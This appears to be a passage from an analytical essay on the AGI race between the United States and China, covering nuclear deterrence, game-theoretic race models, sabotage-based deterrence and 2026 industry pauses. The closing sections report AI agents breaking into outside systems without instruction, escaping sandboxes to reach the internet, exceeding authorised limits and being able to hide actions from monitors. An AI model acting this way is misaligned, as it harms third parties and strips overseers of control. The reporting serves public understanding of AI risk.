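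The Cipher Brief applies this reasoning to China and concludes that it is probably ahead in the race that matters. ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, has more than 100 million daily users, and Alibaba's Qwen models have been downloaded more than 700 million times. China also installs 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots. The robot figure is the strongest evidence because robots do productive work, while downloaded models may go unused and a popular chatbot may not make anyone more productive.

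However, Ding's history may be a poor guide to AGI. Machine tools and computers were useless until people learned to work with them. A firm would have to adapt less to use an AI that could do a whole job, and that AI might help other firms adopt it. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) models tools that only assist people separately from agents that can work alone and copy themselves. Evidence from past technologies applies much better to the tools than to the agents.

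Even if Ding is right, one country could pull far ahead by adopting AI faster than the others, much as the leader does through deployment in Sytsma's model. But adoption would take years, and most of it would happen in public, where rivals could see what worked and copy it.

### Factories, electricity and time

A country with AGI would still have to build the weapons it helped design, as the political scientist James Fearon points out in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a set of papers commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. If AGI produced a brilliant idea for a drone swarm, people would have to set up the factories and make many small decisions about production. The armed forces would then have to reorganise to use the swarm. At each stage, people and departments would disagree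 and hold back information. Fearon therefore suggests that AGI's most important military effect may be on arms production, and that the winner may be the country with the most capable government.

Construction times are long compared with the four-month American lead. Sytsma estimates that a chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build and a data centre 1.25 to 5.5 years. If both countries build at the same speed, the follower's factory still opens four months later, but a follower that builds faster can erase the lead. Suppose the United States takes 30 months to build a new kind of weapons factory, and China starts four months later but needs only 24. China's factory would open two months before the American one.

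China may well build faster. According to the Cipher Brief, it adds more electricity capacity each year than the rest of the world combined. The article also reports that China leads in 66 of the 74 critical technologies that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute tracks, but the tracker is based on influential research papers, so it is weaker evidence of what Chinese factories can make. American restrictions on chips work against China, because a country with plenty of electricity and robots but too few advanced chips can't run as many AI workers as it would like. Each country therefore has part of what it would need to turn AGI into overwhelming force.

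### Nuclear weapons

Gubrud had conceded that a country able to destroy its attacker's cities doesn't need to match the attacker's army. Fearon's main argument is that AGI would not change this. He compares war between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake.

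North Korea is his main example. It has less than half South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion far too dangerous. The example is imperfect, because nobody invaded North Korea in the half-century before its first nuclear test either. It already had China as an ally and enough artillery near the border to devastate Seoul.

To escape this situation, the first country with AGI would need to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them, or to stop nearly all of them on the way. Aschenbrenner thought that better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers and that swarms of tiny drones could sabotage them. Fearon replied that far too many things would have to go right at once. If an attacker had a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 300 launchers, and each attempt was independent, it would have only about a 5 percent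 chance of destroying them all. To raise that chance to 90 percent, it would need a success rate of about 99.96 percent against each launcher. The attempts would not be independent in practice, because one attack on the command system might disable many launchers and one mistake in the plan might spare many.

The attacker also couldn't rehearse the operation against the real enemy. AGI might calculate a high probability of success, but nobody would know whether to trust that estimate. Cyberattacks raise the same problem, and Fearon expects many of them to disable weapons or communications only temporarily.

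Fearon thinks missile defence is even harder. An enemy could add decoys or use missiles that change course at random. It could also avoid missiles by hiding small bombs on the seabed or smuggling them into the country as criminals smuggle drugs. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. If AGI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, countries could move their missile submarines into large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine-hunters couldn't follow.

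Choosing at random is a general defence against a more intelligent opponent. However clever a machine is, it will win on average only a third of its games of rock, paper, scissors against someone who rolls a die to decide. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that opponents in war quickly learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect intelligence will sometimes lose. But being unpredictable doesn't make up for having much worse weapons, because a general whose possible attacks are all hopeless will still lose if he chooses between them at random.

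Fearon concedes that AGI could be decisive if it could control people's minds, for example by manipulating the officers in charge of nuclear weapons, but he thinks nuclear strategy would then be a minor worry. More broadly, he objects that people who assume AGI could have any power that physics permits can always invent a threat that nothing could counter, and that no sensible policy can follow from this.

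The weakest part of his argument is timing. Moving submarines, separating computers from outside networks and building more launchers would take months or years, and a country might not know that it needed these defences. But the attacker would also need a lot of new equipment for a first strike, so it would face delays too, and its preparations might reveal its plans. A gradual takeoff would leave more time for defences than a sudden one. A country depends less on being first if it prepares ways to counter its rivals' AI-enabled weapons, and *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States do so however the technology develops.

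Leaders may also disagree with Fearon about the facts. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the 2025 collection, stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AGI. A government that wrongly thinks its nuclear weapons are about to become useless may behave as dangerously as one that is right.

Nuclear deterrence is most convincing when a country's survival is at stake, and much less certain to protect a remote island or a disputed border, because few governments would risk their capital city for one. Fearon expects that the first armies to use AI well might take or hold such territory, as Azerbaijan did with the help of drones in Nagorno-Karabakh. But he thinks AGI would probably help defenders more than attackers overall, since attackers have to cross open ground under fire from increasingly accurate weapons.

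Only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Some of the others have a nuclear-armed ally, but most would have little protection against a country with AGI that wanted to dominate them. That country might not need to threaten force. Segal warns that if AI begins to improve itself rapidly, countries outside the leading group may never catch up. AI companies could then cut weaker states off from models, data or computing power in a dispute over taxes or regulation.

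## Whether a decisive prize is a reason to race

If the first country with superintelligence might dominate the others, trying to be first can seem prudent. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the democracies have to get there first, because an authoritarian government with a decisive advantage would be intolerable and nobody can rely on such a government to hold back. Like Gubrud's argument about fear, this applies even to a country that has no wish to rule anyone.

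Aschenbrenner added that a lead would make superintelligence safer. If two countries are level when their machines begin to improve themselves, neither can stop to fix a fault without falling behind. A country that is well ahead can slow down at the most dangerous moment and still finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* supports him on this point, because in its model a longer lead allows the leader to be more careful.

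Gan's calibration gives a rough estimate of how much a lead might reduce the risk of catastrophe. It assumes that a takeoff at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and that pausing capabilities work for a year beforehand, while safety research continues, would cut the chance to 40 percent. Both numbers are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than measurements. The same formula gives the following results for pauses of other lengths.

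| Pause before the takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| 4 months | 63% |
| 12 months | 40% |
| 24 months | 18% |

On these assumptions, a four-month lead would add only a little safety, while a two-year lead would add a great deal. The United States seems to lead China in AI models by about four months.

The leader also gives up some of its lead whenever it pauses to work on safety. If it uses its whole lead this way, its rival catches up and the advantage that justified the race is gone. The rival, which did not pause, may then cause the catastrophe. For a lead to protect everyone, the leader has to stop in time and then either share its safety methods or keep enough of its lead to restrain the others.

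### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume, as advocates of racing do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, large enough to defeat a nuclear deterrent, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. They argue that under these assumptions, a race is extremely dangerous even for the country that expects to win it.

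One danger is war. A government that expected an American project to make its nuclear weapons useless would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. It might use cyberattacks, or bomb a few data centres and chip factories, and hope that the United States would not answer with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman see three ways in which the United States might avoid such an attack, and each of them weakens the case for racing:

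- The rival might not realise what superintelligence can do. But then it is not racing, and the United States has nobody to beat.
- The United States might keep its project secret. But the project would need enormous data centres and a lot of electricity, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.
- The rival might expect to win the race itself. But then the race is close, and the lead that was supposed to leave time for safety does not exist.

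Espionage creates a similar problem. If the rival's spies can steal the American model, the project produces no lead. If security keeps them out, the rival may decide that force is its only remaining option.

The builders might also lose control of the system. A system that could defeat every army in the world could defeat theirs too. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is, but they think the premises of the race make it more likely. If AI improved gradually, other countries would keep up and nobody would gain a decisive advantage. The advantage therefore requires a very sudden improvement, which would leave researchers little time to check whether the methods that controlled the last system still work on the next one.

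If the United States won and its AI obeyed orders, the company, official or agency giving those orders would have the same advantage over other Americans as the United States had over other countries. A coup would become much easier. The AI could perhaps refuse unconstitutional orders, as soldiers are supposed to, but someone would have to work out what it should refuse and who should decide. Katzke and Futerman doubt that this would happen in a hurried, secret project, so the race could destroy the liberal democracy it was meant to protect.

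A government might know all this and still race. In an example from the paper, the United States thinks there is a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not, and it considers that outcome as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about survival will then build it. But it would hold back if it could get the chance of a Chinese project below 10 percent, which is why Katzke and Futerman consider the race a problem of trust. They illustrate it with these payoffs for each country.

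| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The country holds back | 10 | 0 |
| The country races | 2 | 1 |

A country that is sure its rival will hold back should hold back too, since 10 is more than 2. If it is sure the rival will race, it should race. Let *q* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so holding back is better whenever *q* is above one in nine, or about 11 percent. With these numbers, even poor inspections might give both sides enough confidence to hold back.

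This result depends heavily on the 2, the value of being the only country that races. If a country puts that value at 9, it needs to be at least 50 percent confident that its rival won't race. If it puts the value above 10, it will race even when it is certain that its rival won't. The risks of war, loss of control and a coup at home are reasons to choose a low value. A government that believes it can control the AI and that nobody will dare attack it will choose a high value, and inspections won't then make it hold back.

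Katzke and Futerman are fairly optimistic about inspection. They admit that a treaty on AI in general would probably fail, because military and civilian programs look alike and inspectors would learn too many secrets. But a project to build superintelligence should be easier to recognise, since it would need the largest data centres. That could change if developers learned to spread the work over many small sites or use far less computing power.

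### Deterrence by sabotage

The threat of a pre-emptive attack might also keep the peace. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, proposes relying on that threat. Schmidt's commission had declared four years earlier that America must win the AI competition, but the paper warns against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because rivals would resist an American attempt to dominate them.

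They call their alternative mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country bids for dominance, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin by spying on it, then secretly interfere with training runs, then openly attack the power supply or computers, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. Each country knows the others can do this, so none tries. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the great powers are already roughly in this position. They want governments to make it more stable by agreeing on what would provoke an attack and by building data centres far from cities. They also want the United States to keep competing in chips and drones, so they are not proposing that it stop developing AI.

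Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack that everybody can see. Under MAIM, a government has to act before a rival achieves dominance, relying on its own judgment of the rival's progress. It may not know how far the rival has got, because better software is easy to hide. AI also improves gradually, so there may be no obvious moment when an ordinary commercial project becomes a bid for dominance.

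A calculation with invented numbers shows why the timing is difficult. Suppose a government would lose 100 if its rival became dominant. An attack has a 50 percent chance of stopping the rival's project, but also a 10 percent chance of starting a nuclear war in which the government would lose 200, which is an expected loss of 20. If the project has a 30 percent chance of success in the government's view, the attack prevents an expected loss of only 15 and isn't worth the risk. It becomes worthwhile once that chance is above 40 percent. The threat to attack is therefore weakest while there is plenty of time and becomes convincing only when the project looks likely to succeed. In a fast takeoff, those two points might be a few weeks apart.

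*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives further reasons to doubt that governments would attack. Superintelligence is still a theoretical possibility, and many officials are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. It is also unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a large programme. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine one bombing the other over work that looks harmless. But the paper does not rule out an attack. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take that risk again if it saw its rival's machines rapidly improving themselves.

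If these doubts are justified, war is less likely than Katzke and Futerman fear, but MAIM is also a weaker deterrent. Sabotage might also fail for practical reasons, because a government could spread its computers over many sites, bury some of them or keep copies of its models elsewhere. A country that expects sabotage has good reason to take these precautions, but together they would undermine the balance that Hendrycks and his co-authors want to preserve.

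Nobody has observed a real crisis of this kind, but people have simulated one in an AI strategy game. Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues described the game's lessons in a 2024 paper that Katzke and Futerman cite. Players who were behind in the race regularly went to war, probably because they regarded the leader's AI as a threat to their country's existence. The game shows that people can find the reasoning behind a pre-emptive attack persuasive. It is weak evidence of how often real leaders would attack, because the players had nothing at stake and the designers had built a powerful prize into the rules.

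### If the prize is smaller

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted that the winner could completely dominate the losers, partly because the losers might soon catch up through espionage. They also argued that a race would make nuclear war more likely and safety research less likely to succeed. They thought cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, could bring most of the expected benefits of racing at a much lower risk.

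Together with *The Manhattan Trap*, this argument leaves advocates of racing with a dilemma. If the prize is total, the race is likely to provoke the most desperate responses. If it isn't, coming second is bearable and there is less reason to take risks. Advocates can answer that the prize may be somewhere in between, so that a country could gain a large and lasting advantage in wealth and weapons without ever being able to disarm its rivals. Such an advantage would justify a lot of effort to gain it, but probably wouldn't justify rivals starting a war to prevent it.

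One way this could happen is through what Tobias Sytsma calls a decisive economic advantage, in which a lead grows over many years. Katzke and Futerman think a slow route to dominance is unlikely, because they expect the losing countries to see it coming and intervene, and the technology to spread across borders in the meantime. Sytsma's simulations partly support them, since cutting the leader off from computing and supplies usually worked unless there was an intelligence explosion. But the follower has to recognise the danger while it can still cut the leader off.

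Even without a decisive prize, a race can also cause a war. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI systems the way one counts aircraft or missiles, so two governments may each believe they are stronger than the other. One of them may already have lost control of its networks to a cyberattack without knowing it. A country that is falling behind might even let machines decide when to launch its nuclear weapons, for fear that people would react too slowly. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic launch system for a similar reason.

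The United States could also race and lose. Rendall and colleagues note that at most one country can come first, and they do not think China is yet committed to a race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American crash programme could turn China into the rival it was meant to beat. They recommend that the United States improve AI safety, alone and with others, and avoid provoking China. President Trump took the opposite view in September 2026, declaring, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

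### Two countries that can speed up

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by RAND, presents one of the simplest mathematical models of how large the prize must be to make racing worthwhile. In the model, there are two identical countries, and exactly one of them will build AGI first. Each decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AI at its normal pace or to accelerate by putting less effort into reducing risks.

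The first country gets *A* and the second gets *B*, which is smaller but still positive because the second country can also use the technology. If both make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to *x*. If either country accelerates, both suffer a cost *c*, which stands for accidents, misuse and conflict. A country whose rival holds back gains by accelerating only if

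(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 40, and a country accelerating alone has an 80 percent chance of coming first. The left side is then 0.3 × 60, or 18. The table shows what happens when the shared cost is below 18 and when it is above 18.

| | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 70 each | 70 each |
| Only one accelerates | 78 for the faster, 42 for the slower | 58 for the faster, 22 for the slower |
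| Both accelerate | 60 each | 40 each |

When the cost is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both end up with 60 instead of the 70 they would get if both held back. When the cost is 30, a country will hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same. But if it expects the rival to accelerate, it will accelerate too, because it bears the cost either way and gets 40 by accelerating but only 22 by holding back.

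The threshold depends on how much the winner takes. If the second country got nothing, a shared cost of up to 30 would not stop the race, but if it got 80, any cost above 6 would make mutual restraint stable. So if governments learn that coming second is nearly as good as coming first, a much smaller fear of disaster is enough to make them hold back.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments see the same risks, which is unlikely. Suppose one puts the shared cost at 10 and the other at 30. The less worried government will accelerate whatever the other does, so the more worried one, if it knows this, will accelerate too.

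Restraint is more likely if the countries choose repeatedly. In a second version of the game, AGI arrives with some probability in each round, and until then both countries can respond to each other's choices. Suppose they agree to hold back, and if either cheats, both accelerate from the next round on. For simplicity, suppose also that income before AGI is the same whatever they choose. In the case where the shared cost is 10 and accelerating alone is worth 18, a country that cheats gets the 18 only if AGI arrives before its rival responds. If the chance of that is 10 percent, cheating gains 1.8 on average but brings on the shared cost of 10. Cheating is worthwhile only if the chance is above 56 percent.

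Two countries that would race if they could choose only once can therefore hold back for a long time, provided each can quickly detect cheating. The agreement is most at risk near the end, when a single undetected sprint might be enough to finish. If accelerating also brings in more paying customers long before AGI arrives, as it has for AI companies, each round offers another reason to cheat.

### A moratorium out of self-interest

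In the RAND game, no danger is great enough to make a country hold back while its rival races. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, get a different result because they make the danger depend on which country wins. They model two countries that can race to superintelligence or pause. The chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

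A state gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival does, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. A *W* of 1 means the winner takes all, and a *W* of 0 means it makes no difference who wins. In a catastrophe both states get −*C*. Unlike in *Racing to the Precipice*, a catastrophe can therefore be much worse than losing to a hated rival.

If two equally capable states in a winner-take-all contest both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of winning, so pausing is worth 0.5 to each. With the paper's standard settings, a state that races while the other pauses wins about 82 percent of the time. If *C* is 1, a win by racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7, so racing alone is worth 0.82 × 0.7, or about 0.57, and the state will race. If *C* is 2, racing alone is worth about 0.45, so the state will pause as long as its rival does.

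The formulas in the paper give the levels of *C* at which equally capable states change their behaviour.

| Winner's advantage *W* | A mutual pause is stable if *C* is above | A state pauses even if its rival races if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (winner takes all) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 2.0 |

In the winner-take-all case, a *C* of 1.6 means that catastrophe is 1.6 times as far below defeat as victory is above it. Anyone who takes human extinction seriously would probably put *C* higher than that. Between 1.6 and 8.9, however, the states can also get stuck in a race, because neither will pause while the other races, even though both would be better off if both paused. Each state will pause without needing to trust the other only if *C* is above 8.9.

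A moratorium needs both states to pause, and if one is far ahead, the follower is the obstacle. Suppose the leader would win 95 percent of the time if both paused. It has little to gain by taking risks, so it pauses whatever the follower does. The follower has almost no chance of winning unless it takes risks, so in a winner-take-all contest it will race unless *C* is above 3.9. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a long lead made the race safer. Here it makes the leader more cautious but the follower more reckless.

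Roussel and colleagues also find that states are more willing to pause when they are less sure who would win. Doubling the paper's measure of technological uncertainty lowers the threshold for a stable pause in the winner-take-all case from 1.6 to about 0.8, because cutting corners then does less to improve a state's chances of winning.

The word "pause" is misleading in this model because it means developing AI carefully, not stopping. A state that pauses can still win, and if both pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, with no risk. A true moratorium would also delay the benefits, perhaps for decades, and the model leaves out that delay. The model's 15 percent figure is a guess based on surveys of researchers.

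Roussel and colleagues believe that governments are coming to see losing control of AI as worse than they once did, which would move the world towards a stable pause. They cite open letters by scientists, opinion polls, the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and President Biden's executive order on AI the same year. But President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his Action Plan that July was called *Winning the Race*. Governments do not necessarily share the worries of voters and scientists. Two of the paper's authors also have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but readers can check the paper's algebra for themselves.

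### Three laboratories and a shared danger

Companies face a similar problem. Drew Fudenberg, who worked on patent races in 1983, returned to the subject with Andrew Koh in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). The paper studies two firms that share the risk of a disaster and choose how fast to advance towards a safety threshold that rises over time. According to Gan's summary, the firms can go on racing for ever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Agreeing on a slower pace is harder when they can hide what their systems can do. Secrecy could make the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* safer, but that model did not include agreements between them.

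Gan tries to measure how much of the danger comes from the race itself. In the model, three identical laboratories each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three. If they avoid one, the contest is winner-take-most: one laboratory wins a commercial prize and ends up worth four times as much as each of the others. A laboratory that finishes a year before two rivals that are tied with each other wins the prize 55 percent of the time.

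Gan compares this race with a rule that sets the same research share for all three laboratories, at the level that maximizes their combined value.

| | Share of computing spent on capabilities | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They choose separately, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
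| A common rule that may delay AI by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The numbers in the first row are inputs, not estimates or findings. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from the AI Futures Project, and Gan assumed the 50 percent. The other rows are results that follow from those inputs.

The common rule almost stops work on capabilities, yet the takeoff still ends in less than six years because Gan assumes that available computing power doubles every six months. After 69 months there is nearly 3,000 times as much, so even a tiny share of it can produce a lot of progress on capabilities.

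Delay is valuable in the model because safety researchers keep learning, and each year of their work cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. If they learned nothing, the laboratories would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule, since delay would only mean living with dangerous systems for longer. Gan also assumes that safety research is as productive on weak models as on strong ones. Anthropic was founded on the opposite belief, that some of the worst problems appear only in systems near human level. If Anthropic is right, several years of waiting with weak models would add less safety than the table suggests.

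Apart from impatience, the laboratories race because each wants the prize and bears only a third of the danger its speed creates. Gan removes these causes one at a time to see how much each contributes to the gap between 75 and 6 percent.

- If the contest for the prize goes first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 percent. This closes 91 percent of the gap.
- If each laboratory first has to count all the danger from its own research, the chance falls to 33 percent. Removing the contest then takes it down to 6 percent, which closes only 39 percent of the gap.

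The order in which the two causes are removed matters because they multiply each other's effects. A laboratory that ignores two-thirds of the danger gives every benefit of speed, including a better chance at the prize, three times as much weight relative to the danger. Removing either cause therefore also weakens the other. The average over both orders is 65 percent, a fairer summary than "over 90 percent".

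The prize also matters less if the race is less dangerous. When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed to 25 percent, the contest accounts for 69 percent of the gap if it is counted first and 44 percent on average. If the chance is below about 12 percent, the laboratories would spend more than half their computing on capabilities even with no prize for speed. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for a catastrophe. Gan reasonably replies that the chance should be higher for a takeoff at full speed than for AI in general, but nobody knows how much higher. If the laboratories believe the danger is small, the prize may not be why they hurry.

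The number of competitors also makes a large difference. With two laboratories, each uses 11 percent of its computing for capabilities, and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent. With four, each uses the maximum of 95 percent, and the chance is 81 percent. Gan assumes here that adding laboratories does not make the industry more dangerous at a given pace, so the increase comes entirely from stronger competition.

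One of Gan's results seems to contradict the usual worry about open research. If all three laboratories published their discoveries about capabilities immediately, they would slow down to the pace of the common rule. None could get ahead, so speed would no longer help to win the prize. Each laboratory's work would also move all three forward, so each would face the full danger of what it added. In practice, companies publish late and keep their best ideas to themselves, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published. The result is therefore more useful as an illustration of how much the race depends on the chance to be first.

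Devoting more computing to safety helps less than one might expect, because laboratories respond to a less dangerous race by speeding up. If every laboratory devoted 25 percent of its computing to safety, they would put all the rest into capabilities, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 54 percent. If they devoted the same share to safety under a common rule, the chance would be about 4 percent. Gan therefore expects little effect on speed from the White House Accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but lets each company choose its own pace.

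A single careful laboratory cannot do much either. If one of the three slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as if all three had slowed to that pace.

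## Attempts to slow down together in 2026

In Gan's model, a laboratory that slows down alone removes only a small part of the danger, because its rivals carry on. In February 2026, Anthropic gave a similar reason for withdrawing a promise to stop. During the rest of the year, companies and governments that expected a large prize from AI made several attempts at restraint. The seriousness of each attempt can be judged by how much it slowed the participants, whether it depended on rivals doing the same, and whether outsiders could check it.

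### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, describing levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would need. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic's commitment to pause applied whatever its competitors did, so the company could have lost its place near the front by keeping it.

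The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem. If one developer stopped to add safeguards while others continued without them, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

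In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three more reasons:

- Nobody could tell whether some models had crossed the policy's thresholds. They passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that it was high. By the time a longer laboratory trial ended, more powerful models were available.
- American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and the federal government had done little about AI safety.
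- One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. A RAND report had found that nobody could yet protect a model against the most capable state hackers, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

These are real difficulties, but a company with no rivals could respond to all of them by waiting. Competition is what makes waiting expensive.

Anthropic replaced the old promise with three that depend on its competitors. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

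| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such a case | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
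| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at no greater cost | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises requires Anthropic to delay if the race is close and even one competitor is careless. *Racing to the Precipice* concludes that close races are the most dangerous.

The second promise also has a weakness if everyone adopts it. Two laboratories might both be willing to wait, but if each first needs strong evidence that the other is careful, neither will. The evidence is harder to get when there are many competitors. If Anthropic has four competitors and thinks each is 80 percent likely to be careful, the chance that all four are careful is about 41 percent, assuming their conduct is independent. Anthropic admits that it will often have too little information to know which situation it is in.

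### Pauses after the summer incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests, as Anadolu Agency reported. These incidents showed the danger of losing control of AI to people who had considered it theoretical.

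In August, OpenAI announced a two-week halt in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its security and monitoring. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. In another statement, OpenAI said that the pause "did not halt all research".

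OpenAI's second pause began around 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved from one system to another and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and resumed on 1 October, so both of its pauses are over.

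This second pause covered OpenAI's internal use of its best models as well as their training. That made it a bigger sacrifice than it sounds, because the company's researchers had to work without the models' help.

In August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks. OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters. This cost OpenAI sales when Anthropic was already earning more. But OpenAI still introduced GPT-6.1 Terra that month and could keep using the shelved model for research.

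OpenAI's two pauses total 25 days, about half the time a model typically leads Epoch's index, so they could matter commercially. They matter much less for safety in general, since on Gan's assumptions a 25-day pause before a takeoff would cut the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to about 73 percent. However, OpenAI used its pauses to fix specific holes through which agents had escaped, and such fixes may be worth more than an average month of safety research.

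No company made its pause conditional on a rival's. OpenAI paused even though nobody had promised to wait for it, which would have seemed unlikely given Anthropic's argument in February. But OpenAI alone decided when its systems were safe enough to start again. Two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

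### A call to pace the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei (2026) called for more than a pause for repairs. He wrote that the industry had to improve its models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. One reason was that AI was starting to help build its own successors. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. He thought that within six to twelve months, more capable agents that behaved like those in the attack could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

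The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. They check whether it really follows the safety practices it claims to follow, and they report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
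3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, including China's.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. Outside evaluators hardly slow a company down, but they could supply the evidence about competitors that Anthropic's policy requires. The second step would slow companies down, and Amodei conceded that some forms of it would be legally difficult and need government support. Competition law is an obvious obstacle because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

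His peers mostly welcomed the essay. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would also bring in outside evaluators. Elon Musk endorsed the call too, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he said research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. Unlike a slowdown, this would let companies go on building stronger models, though it would reduce misuse by customers. It would also make it harder for rivals to see how far ahead those companies were.

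Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that his company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported that month. In effect, he argued that each company could decide for itself when to wait. Employees of leading laboratories also signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, though it cannot bind their employers.

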